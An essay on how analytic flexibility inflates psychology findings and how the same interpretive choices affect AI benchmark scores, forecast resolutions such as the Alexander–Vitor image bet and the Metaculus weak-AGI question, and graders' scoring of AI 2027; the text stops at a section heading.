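# Preventing Flexible Interpretation in AI Capability Forecasts and Evaluation Claims

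## Analytic flexibility and what it means for claims about AI

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of analysing or interpreting evidence after seeing some of it. Researchers in psychology and medicine have long studied it as a source of published findings that seem solid but fail when another team repeats the experiment. It can also affect claims about what artificial intelligence can do, or will soon be able to do, even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a forecaster might predict that AI will match human experts at some task by 2027, and when that year arrives, people might disagree about which experts count and how close the match must be. Similarly, a developer might report that its model solved 80% of the problems on a test, while an outside laboratory using the same problems but different settings gets 65%.

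### How honest researchers produced false findings

In a typical psychology experiment, researchers give two groups different treatments and compare the groups on some measure. Even if the treatment does nothing, the groups will differ slightly by chance, so researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". A researcher who tests a useless treatment once therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result when there is no real effect.

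That 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. Suppose a researcher runs ten independent tests of effects that do not exist. Each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out negative, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 40%. If the researcher reports only a test that came out positive, readers will see what looks like a single test with a 5% false-positive rate.

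*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices researchers make about what to measure, whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and what to compare. These choices are more mundane than running ten unrelated tests and hiding nine, which few people do. The paper looked at how about 30 articles in one leading journal handled suspiciously fast reaction times. Some researchers excluded anything faster than 100 milliseconds, others set the cutoff at 150, 200 or 300, and others dropped the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one helps their result.

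To show where this leads, the three psychologists ran a real experiment that appeared to prove something impossible, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). Every number was true, but the first write-up left out much of what the psychologists had done. They had tested 34 participants, some of whom heard a children's song in a third condition that they dropped. They had also asked about political orientation, early-bird specials and the square root of 100, among other things, which gave them many possible adjustments to try. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, without deciding in advance when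 to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues also measured how much each choice raises the false-positive rate from its nominal 5%. They generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, starting with two groups of 20, and analysed each sample flexibly. Measuring two related outcomes, and testing each of them plus their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Optional stopping, here meaning a test at 20 people per group and another after ten more if the first was not significant, raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and running three conditions but reporting whichever comparison was significant raised it to 12.6%.

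These modest increases compound. Two outcomes plus optional stopping gave a false-positive rate of 14.4%. Adding the gender adjustment raised it to 30.9%, and adding the spare condition raised it to 60.7%, so a researcher who uses all four freedoms on a treatment that does nothing is more likely than not to find an effect. The simple formula assumes independent tests and overstates the rate when tests overlap. It gives 14.3% for three tests, compared with the 9.5% for two correlated measures and their average. Testing more often during data collection also raises the rate. A researcher who starts with ten people per group and tests again after adding each further person to each group, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

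Researchers can change their hypotheses, as well as their analyses, after seeing the results. Kerr (1998) named this practice in *HARKing*, short for hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher sees a pattern, thinks of an explanation, and writes the paper as though the explanation had come first. *The Costs of HARKing*, a later reply to Kerr, compares this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes, but it partly defends the practice. It argues that blaming HARKing for low replication rates is premature, in part because Kerr's list of costs does not account for peer review or public access to data and materials.

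### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that analytic flexibility causes trouble even when a researcher runs only one analysis. They doubted that researchers regularly try one analysis after another until something works, as the simulation may suggest. Call the data y, the set of analytic choices φ, and the resulting test T(y; φ). A researcher who fixes φ beforehand runs one test. A researcher who is "fishing" runs many tests, with φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and reports the best. The case between these is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher truthfully reports running a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different. Those unrun analyses are the forking paths, and the advertised 5% error rate does not account for them.

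Their worked example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a short mathematics test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. The theory predicts that context matters. It could accommodate an effect found only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. Researchers must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and where to put independents. Each decision looks sensible once the data are in view, so one scientific hypothesis corresponds to dozens of statistical ones.

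Gelman and Loken discuss a published paper on men's arm circumference, social class and attitudes to redistribution. Its key result was not significant among American participants on the original attitude scale, but became significant after the researchers removed two questions they judged unreliable in an American context. The removal may well have been right, but it still depended on the data.

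*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested how much the untaken paths matter in practice. It took 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data for one claim in each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite effect. So the choice of path often changes the size of an effect, and changes the conclusion about a quarter of the time. That is serious, but well below the 61% in the worst-case simulation.

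### What happened when other teams repeated the studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known test of the published record. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available and publicly registering each plan beforehand. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 35 of those (36%) did so again when repeated, and the average effect was about half the original size. The replications had an average statistical power of 0.92, so around 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and as large as first reported.

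Analytic flexibility is only one reason a replication can fail. The setting may have changed, or the replication may have missed a real effect by chance. Journals' preference for positive results also makes the published evidence look stronger than it is, even when each analysis is sound.

"Replicated" also has no single definition, which complicates forecasting. The Open Science Collaboration used five kinds of evidence. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects held up, while 68% were significant when the original and new data were pooled. A newer and broader study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), covered 164 papers and reported a headline rate of 49.3%. It also tried thirteen ways of judging success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecast that most of the findings would hold up would therefore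 have been right under some of those methods and wrong under others.

### The same choices in AI forecasts and evaluations

Most measured claims about AI rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring what Matters* that the tasks and the scoring stand in for some broader ability. GSM8K, for instance, uses grade-school word problems, scored by whether the final answer matches exactly, to stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. People usually want to make a claim about that reasoning, but the score measures only performance on the word problems.

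Testing a language model on a benchmark requires a harness, which is the software and settings around the model during the test. The harness includes the prompts that present the questions, any tools the model may use, the number of retries, the limits on time or length, and the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. These details greatly affect the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the specific test examples and prompt, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system *cannot* do something dangerous.

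A forecast question asks about a future event in a form that people can answer with a probability or a number, such as "Will any AI system score at least 90% on this benchmark by 31 December 2027?" Resolution is the later decision that the answer is yes, no, or a given value, or that the question cannot be settled. The resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision.

With these terms in hand, the experimenter's choices carry over fairly directly.

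| Choice in an experiment | Counterpart in AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Resolution criterion | Which event or score counts as "yes" |
| Exclusion rule | Invalid-output rule | Whether unreadable answers count as wrong, get a retry or drop out |
| Stopping rule | Deadline | How long to wait before calling a forecast wrong |
| Selective publication | Selective benchmark reporting | Which of the tests run appear in the announcement |

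The rule for handling invalid outputs can change a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and the evaluation harness cannot read the other 15 answers. The model scores 60% if those 15 count as errors and about 71% if they are excluded. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers specify in advance what counts as an invalid output and how to handle it, much as careful experimenters decide beforehand which participants to exclude.

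*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible set-ups. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning the models moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, and Vaccaro offers it only as an illustration. Still, a paper reporting a few selectively chosen set-ups could support almost any conclusion about whether language models anchor.

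### Where the analogy fails

Many AI claims involve no significance test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without a 5% threshold there is no false-positive rate to inflate, so the 61% figure does not carry over to AI. But researchers can still choose which analysis to report. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in predicting how widely social media posts spread. A model predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, largely because so few posts do. With the same data and model specification, predictions of the number of re-posts explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both might well publish only the first.

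Gelman and Loken concede that flexible analysis does little harm where real differences are large and measurement is precise. If a new model raises the score on a benchmark from 10% to 90%, the choice of parsing rule is unlikely to explain the gain, but it could explain a two-point lead over a competitor.

Psychologists mostly hoped to find an effect, but a company testing its model for dangerous abilities may prefer to find nothing. That case is closer to "null-hacking", the use of the same analytic flexibility to reach a null result, which Maziarz discusses in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*

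The Open Science Collaboration needed about three years for its 100 replications, whereas anyone with access to a released model can often rerun a test in minutes. Vaccaro says that trying one more configuration takes "seconds and pennies". This helps outside checkers, but it helps the original researchers just as much, because they can try fifty prompts in an afternoon and publish one. Rerunning the published prompt will then reproduce the published number without revealing the other forty-nine attempts. Fast reruns also weaken preregistration, the time-stamped public plan that psychologists adopted as a remedy (with mixed results, on Maziarz's reading of the evidence). As Thomas and colleagues point out, the plan protects against tinkering only if the data do not exist yet, and anyone with access to a released model can generate the data before writing the plan.

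Forecasts are better protected in one respect, because they are dated. A forecaster who published a prediction in 2024 cannot rewrite it in 2026 to fit what happened. But if the prediction was vague, such as that AI would "transform" software engineering, the forecaster can still decide what counts as transformation after seeing the outcome, so the date offers little protection.

A bet gives a forecaster an opponent who would lose money under a generous reading of the forecast and will object to it. Reviewers in psychology usually saw only the finished paper and had no stake in the result. A commentator who publishes a forecast without betting on it has no such opponent, and may well be the person who later grades it.

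## How a single forecast comes to be disputed

Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. They may interpret a vague term such as "reliably" differently, or face a case that nobody considered when the forecast was written. If the test that was meant to settle the forecast no longer exists, someone may propose a similar one. The resolution source (the publication, dataset, leaderboard or judge that the criteria name to decide the outcome) may also change or disappear. The choice of judge can matter as much as the forecast's wording.

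A small bet about AI-generated images ran into most of these problems between 2022 and 2025, even though it had written terms, an opponent and a named judge.

### The image-composition bet

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, made attractive pictures but was bad at compositionality, which here means arranging the parts of a scene as a sentence describes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few more months of research to fix this. A commenter, Vitor, replied that truly solving it looked "AI-complete", roughly as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet. As Alexander (2025) recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they staked $100 on what image models could do on 1 June 2025.

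They chose five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil-painted man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D-rendered astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

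Alexander would pick the best model available, and it would draw each scene ten times. He would win if at least three of the five scenes had at least one image that was right "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

Few forecasts have terms as good as these, which fix the date, the threshold and the number of attempts. The terms are also fairly generous, since a model that gets a scene right only one time in ten still has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one correct image in ten tries.

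Three months later, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had rendered three scenes correctly: the cat, the llama and the farmer. Another Google model, PARTI, had rendered two correctly, and a third on its eleventh image. He didn't count the third because the bet's terms allowed only ten.

The terms were less helpful on other points. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. In 2022 he described this as a demand that was not in the original bet, though in 2025 he wrote that the two sides had agreed to it. Either way, nobody had specified what a robot farmer should look like. Alexander accepted one as "sort of an attempt" at a farmer because it had a little hat, and argued that the model deserved some leniency because the switch to robots had made the prompt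 harder. In the same post, he had refused DALL-E 2 credit for this scene because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine of the ten approved the best cat image, but they split five to five on the best llama image. Some doubted that the globe on the animal's rear was a bell, some thought the robot might be holding it, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or stood inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that Imagen had succeeded on one of the five scenes. The tie on the llama could not have decided the bet, although it gets most of the attention in retellings, because a yes would have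 brought Imagen only to two scenes and Alexander needed the farmer as well.

Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. No rater put the bell on the llama's tail, and two guesses had it around the neck or hanging from the snout. This is a good way to stop raters from seeing what they expect to see, but it is a harsh test, because a person describing a picture freely will leave out details that are there.

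Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024 Surge AI tried again with two newer models, Midjourney and DALL-E 3, using ten images per scene and five raters. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its images. DALL-E 3 was judged to have succeeded on two of the five scenes, with the cat correct in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It never put the bell on the tail or the key in the raven's mouth. It came close on the astronaut scene. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the image thought the red at the fox's mouth looked like a tongue or a cherry.

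| Scene | Alexander's count, Sept 2022 (Imagen) | Outside raters, Sept 2022 (Imagen) | Outside raters, Jan 2024 (DALL-E 3) | Final count, June 2025 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell on llama's tail | Yes | Split 5–5 | No | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No, two near misses | Yes |
| Farmer with red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
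| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

By then other people had staked money and reputation on the answer. Traders on prediction markets had put a 62% probability on Chen granting the win in 2023, and they were furious. Alexander quotes one who asked "Are you kidding me?" and another who said Chen was clearly "an asshole". The verdict depended on whether an astronaut was holding a fox, because Chen had already accepted the cat and the farmer and one more scene would have been enough to win.

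In December 2024 Alexander looked at pictures from Imagen 3 and thought they deserved three out of five, but he could not reach Chen and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, but had to allow for a yellow tint across the whole picture to count the basketball as red. This allowance did not affect the result, because four scenes would have been more than enough to win. Alexander also came to agree with the judges he had argued with, writing that the earlier models had been getting some scenes right by coincidence.

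### Winning the terms and settling the argument

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won on the specifics but rejected the conclusion he drew from the result. Marcus has long argued that systems like these lack a real grasp of how parts combine into wholes. Alexander's post opened by describing the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality", but success on five prompts cannot show mastery.

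Marcus had two main reasons. The first was that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a company could have prepared examples to cover them. The second was that GPT-4o still failed on new prompts of a similar kind. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and got errors on all four tries. GPT-4o did draw one new scene correctly, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball.

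He is right about the word "master", and Alexander partly concedes this, since his own post ends with a more elaborate fox picture that GPT-4o got wrong. The contamination argument is weaker as an explanation of the result. Training on five known prompts would not account for the frisbee, and the model was plainly much better than DALL-E 2 in general. Still, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out contamination. Publishing a bet's prompts in advance makes it hard to change the terms later, but it also gives developers time to train on them, in this case three years.

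The bet also did not closely match Alexander's original remark. He had expected the problem to go away within a few months. By the outside raters' count, it was still there after eighteen months, and he officially won after three years. He won comfortably because the deadline he negotiated was far more cautious than the prediction that started the argument.

Marcus, who already had a bet with Miles Brundage on broader AI achievements running to the end of 2027, closed by offering a new one, that counterexamples would still be easy to find on that date. "Easy to find" would need a much more precise definition before anyone could settle the bet. Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, but a less practised critic might need a day, so the bettors would have to agree on whose search time counts.

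### A test that nobody runs any more

The image bet at least had a test that anyone with access to a model could run. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has no such luck. It is one of the best-known AI questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and journalists and researchers often cite its median as a forecast of general AI. The original wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, defines the system by four abilities:

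- It can "reliably" pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
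- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all four, and must be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted on X that three of the four criteria had been met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. This is a fair rough guide to progress, but it doesn't fit the criteria, because he names three different systems and the question requires one. A later model could presumably do everything the earlier ones did, but somebody would have to demonstrate it or its developer would have to confirm it.

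The Turing test is the hardest of the three to check because the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike chatbots, no longer exists. The organisers ran it in its traditional form for the last time in 2018, dropped the panel of judges the next year, and then stopped holding it. The question opened in January 2020, so it relied from the start on a contest that was ending or already over. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the 2018 finals had four judges, each of whom questioned every bot alongside a human for 25 minutes. A bot that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal.

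The evidence for the GPT-4.5 claim comes from a different test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person.

The phrase "of the type" allows a substitute but doesn't specify how close it must be. If the 73% carried over to the Loebner format and the judges decided independently, GPT-4.5 would fool at least two of four judges about 94% of the time. The dispute is over whether the 73% does carry over. A judge with 25 minutes can more easily find a weak point and keep pressing on it than a judge with five.

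The meaning of "reliably" is open to dispute even for the original contest. If a bot imitates people perfectly, each judge can only guess, with a 50% chance of picking the bot. The chance that at least two of the four judges pick it is then 11/16, or about 69%, so a perfect imitator would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. To win every time, a bot would have to seem more human to the judges than real people do.

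The other criteria have gaps too. Winning on the original Winograd challenge may not count, since the wording requires a robust version such as Winogrande. The limit of ten SAT exams made some sense in 2020, but outsiders cannot verify it for a model trained on much of the public internet if the developer did not publish the data. The game criterion is precise, but a clumsy agent that wandered into every room would meet it, while a more skilled one that went straight for the exit would not. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map of the first level, which a player can finish after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms.

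Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the criteria are too easy. A developer could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and the game, and satisfy much of the list without building a general system. On that view, the question may resolve before the kind of AI described in its title exists, even though its detailed criteria currently keep it open.

Two companion questions suggest how this could end. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which had only five forecasters, resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. Its outcome depended on the prize itself, so nothing else could be substituted. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, who put the probability at 60%, but it was not immediately resolved when it closed.

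The main question was still open in mid-2026. About 1,700 people had forecast on it, and Metaculus gave their median as 23 June 2028, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2026 to March 2032. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. By late October 2025 it had slipped to October 2027, and it then slipped another eight months, although AI systems did not get worse in that time. A likely explanation is that forecasters were increasingly predicting when someone would run the remaining tests and when the people in charge would accept the results, though the medians alone cannot prove it.

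### Who gets to decide

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the original wording calls for a vote by the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him". The resolution date would then be the day when someone first described the system and its abilities in public. A panel in 2028 could therefore set that date in 2026, and forecasters who had spent two years predicting a later date would have been wrong.

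On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader asked how the creator would decide the outcome. The creator replied that he would look back when the market closed and resolve it to yes "if i feel like" the criteria were met. Another trader immediately pointed out that nobody might have tried the Loebner test by then. Metaculus and its competitors have procedures for handling such disputes, but a person still has to interpret the same wording.

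Naming the judge in the question is one way to stop the argument. The Metaculus version of the image bet, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), had "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" in its full title. This makes the question easy to resolve, because Chen can say whether he is satisfied. But forecasters must now predict how strict Chen will be about details such as bells and basketballs, as well as how good image models will be. The bet itself named a different judge, Gwern, who might have been more lenient.

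Forecasters who judge their own predictions have the most freedom in interpreting them, and some use it carefully. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews its writer's predictions about what AI would be able to make from a single one-paragraph prompt. One of the more ambitious was a visual novel that he would "consider to be decidedly better" than a particular existing game. He consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, and both responded that one of the easier versions had probably come true, citing games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. He doubted this because he suspected that most of those games had taken far more human work than one paragraph, but he added that a good set-up could probably meet his strict wording anyway. He therefore judged that the capability probably existed, without having an example that met the criterion. Anyone grading a long forecast with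 dozens of such items, like the scenario *AI 2027*, has to make this kind of judgement repeatedly.

### Conceding before the deadline

Alexander claimed a win nearly three years early and had to retract it. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu instead accepted a loss early. In 2022 the two researchers thought some of their colleagues were too alarmed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, so they offered an even-odds bet against fast progress. They would lose if any one of several milestones they listed happened before 2026. Barnett conceded and paid in 2023, less than a year after making the bet, and Besiroglu also paid.

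Nobody had established that a milestone had been met. Barnett wrote that he did not think he had lost yet, but that he very probably would lose, and that if he won, it would likely be on a technicality. In his retrospective, he went through the weaknesses of each milestone.

The discussion that followed showed that the terms were still open to interpretation. One milestone required more than 80% on every task in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A commenter thought GPT-4 had probably met it already, but GPT-4's published score of 86.4% was an average, so it could have scored well below that in some subjects. Another milestone was spending a billion dollars to train a single model, and readers disagreed about whether a company would meet it by buying a two-billion-dollar supercomputer and training ten models on it. One thought the hardware was what mattered, but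 another pointed out that this contradicted the wording. There was also confusion about who had made the bet. One man believed he had accepted it in a comment, but Barnett thought the man had only said he was open to it.

A concession like this deserves more trust than an early claim of victory, because the person conceding loses money. It is weaker as evidence about AI. It shows that Barnett had changed his mind and no longer believed in his own milestones, and citing the bet later as proof that AI beat expectations in 2023 would overstate what it shows. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slower after all.

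### When the source changes

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, with 421 respondents after filtering. Several questions used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous abilities in its models. At the time, OpenAI published a scorecard that rated each model from Low to Critical in four categories. The survey asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model at High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, High or above for persuasion, and Medium or above for cybersecurity and for model autonomy.

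In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities differently and did not track persuasion. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the CBRN and persuasion questions would therefore resolve as ambiguous. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved yes, because the models Deep Research and o3-mini had reached Medium under the old rules.

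AI Digest had little alternative on the persuasion question, but it could have kept the CBRN question open until December by treating OpenAI's new category as the successor to the old one. OpenAI still had a High threshold for biological and chemical capability, and had reported that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach it. A few months earlier, it had described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would have counted as High. Keeping the question open would have been defensible, but so was declining to score forecasters on a threshold they had never seen.

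Cancelling questions when a source disappears also biases the results. A question such as "will this happen by December?" can resolve yes at any time, but it can resolve no only in December. When the source vanished in April, the two questions that had already resolved yes stayed in the survey, and the other two were cancelled. A respondent who had given all four low probabilities would take the full penalty on the first two and get no credit on the others, even if neither event would have happened by December.

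The same survey had smaller surprises. One question covered the combined revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but xAI then acquired the social network X, which had a lot of income unrelated to AI. AI Digest decided to estimate the AI part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, it accepted only single attempts, so it rejected a reported 71.7% for o3, which it understood to be the best of five. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the latest available result covered only five of the seven tasks, and the survey team read it off a graph. The team explained each of these decisions openly, which lets readers disagree with them, but it made some of them after the forecasts were in.

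### What one contested resolution costs

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a 90% forecast:

- if the answer is yes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if the answer is no, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The 85 forecasters on the Metaculus question about Chen had a community prediction of 90%. The question resolved no, so the crowd scored 0.81 by this measure. If Chen's raters had decided that the astronaut was holding the fox, the same forecast about the same pictures would have scored 0.01.

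In general, a switch from yes to no changes the score for a forecast p by p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. The forecaster loses nothing at 50%, 0.80 at 90%, and 0.98 at 99%. The most confident forecasters therefore have the most to lose from a strict judge, which partly explains the language on the prediction markets.

Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of one disputed resolution, but perhaps less than one would hope. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a comparison on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, a gap of 0.0018. One switched resolution on a 90% forecast moves an average over 177 questions by 0.80/177, or about 0.0045, which is more than the gap. (Critics have challenged the result on other grounds, and without a statistical adjustment the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.)

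The switch would worsen both scores, so its effect on the ranking depends on how far apart the forecasts were. If the model had said 90% and the crowd 70%, the model's score on that question would worsen by 0.80 and the crowd's by 0.40. Averaged over 177 questions, the difference of 0.40 is about 0.0023, which is still enough for one judge's reading of one question to reverse the ranking.

Sensible forecasters allow for the chance that the judge will reject the evidence. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AI will have some ability by the deadline, but thinks there is a one in four chance that the judge won't accept the proof. Their best forecast is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. A reader who takes that 71% as an opinion about AI will think the forecaster seriously doubts the technology, when most of the doubt is about the judge.

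## How graders' choices change the score of a long forecast

To score a forecast with dozens of claims, a grader has to decide which claims are definite enough to check, what each one meant, how to measure the gap between claim and outcome, how much weight each claim deserves, and how to average the results. Reasonable people make these decisions differently, and they usually make them after seeing what happened.

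The best-documented case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its five authors, including Scott Alexander, who made the image bet, tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", which gave later graders many specific claims to check.

### The authors grade *AI 2027*

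*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of the 2025 part of its own scenario. It estimates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The headline figure of about 65% came from averaging by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

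Most of the gap comes from compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and compute was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 0.53 to produce a mean of 0.75. With compute as one of five equally weighted categories, the same numbers would average 0.62.

AI Futures Project preferred the category averages because it is mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and it can track capability directly. This reason is sensible, and the choice lowered its own score. But someone who thinks compute drives most progress could defend 75% just as well.

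The choice of averaging method alone moves the adjusted date of the scenario's takeoff by almost a year. The scenario has the takeoff (the run from automated coding to superintelligence) beginning about 21 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted pace, it would begin after 36 months, in April 2028, and at 84%, after 25 months, in May 2027.

The score for coding time horizon depended on which version of the prediction was used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, progress ran at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The 0.66 figure comes from comparing actual progress with the curve in the graph that the authors originally shared, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure uses a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, chosen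 from the trajectories in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors reported both figures, but a reader who had relied on the graph could reasonably insist on 0.66.

The scenario also predicted uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research. After publication, METR reported a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. It now thinks uplift reached the original early-2025 estimate only at the end of that year. The year's progress counts for almost nothing if a grader scores the level of uplift, but for a lot if the grader scores its growth. AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably got the forecast graded "unfairly harshly".

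### Weeks late or a third too slow

Four months earlier, an outside reader had graded the scenario more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". One prediction was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems. The outside reader accepted results in which a model makes many attempts in parallel and submits the best one, which put Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August. AI Futures Project put the same model at 74.5%. Measured from AI Futures Project's starting point of 72%, Opus 4.1 had made 62% of the predicted gain by the first score and 19% by the second.

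Commenters disputed the verdict even when parallel attempts were allowed. One calculated that the scenario required models to improve by about three points a month and that they had improved by two, which is 33% slower. The same scores could also be described as a delay of a few weeks, which was a large share of the time covered because the forecast was only about six months old. Commenters also disagreed about whether "August" meant the beginning or end of the month.

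Another prediction was about scores on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, but by September developers were reporting scores on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The grader treated the two as interchangeable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored eight points higher on the new version and OpenAI's Operator had scored seven points lower, so it is hard to tell whom the substitution favoured.

### The later updates

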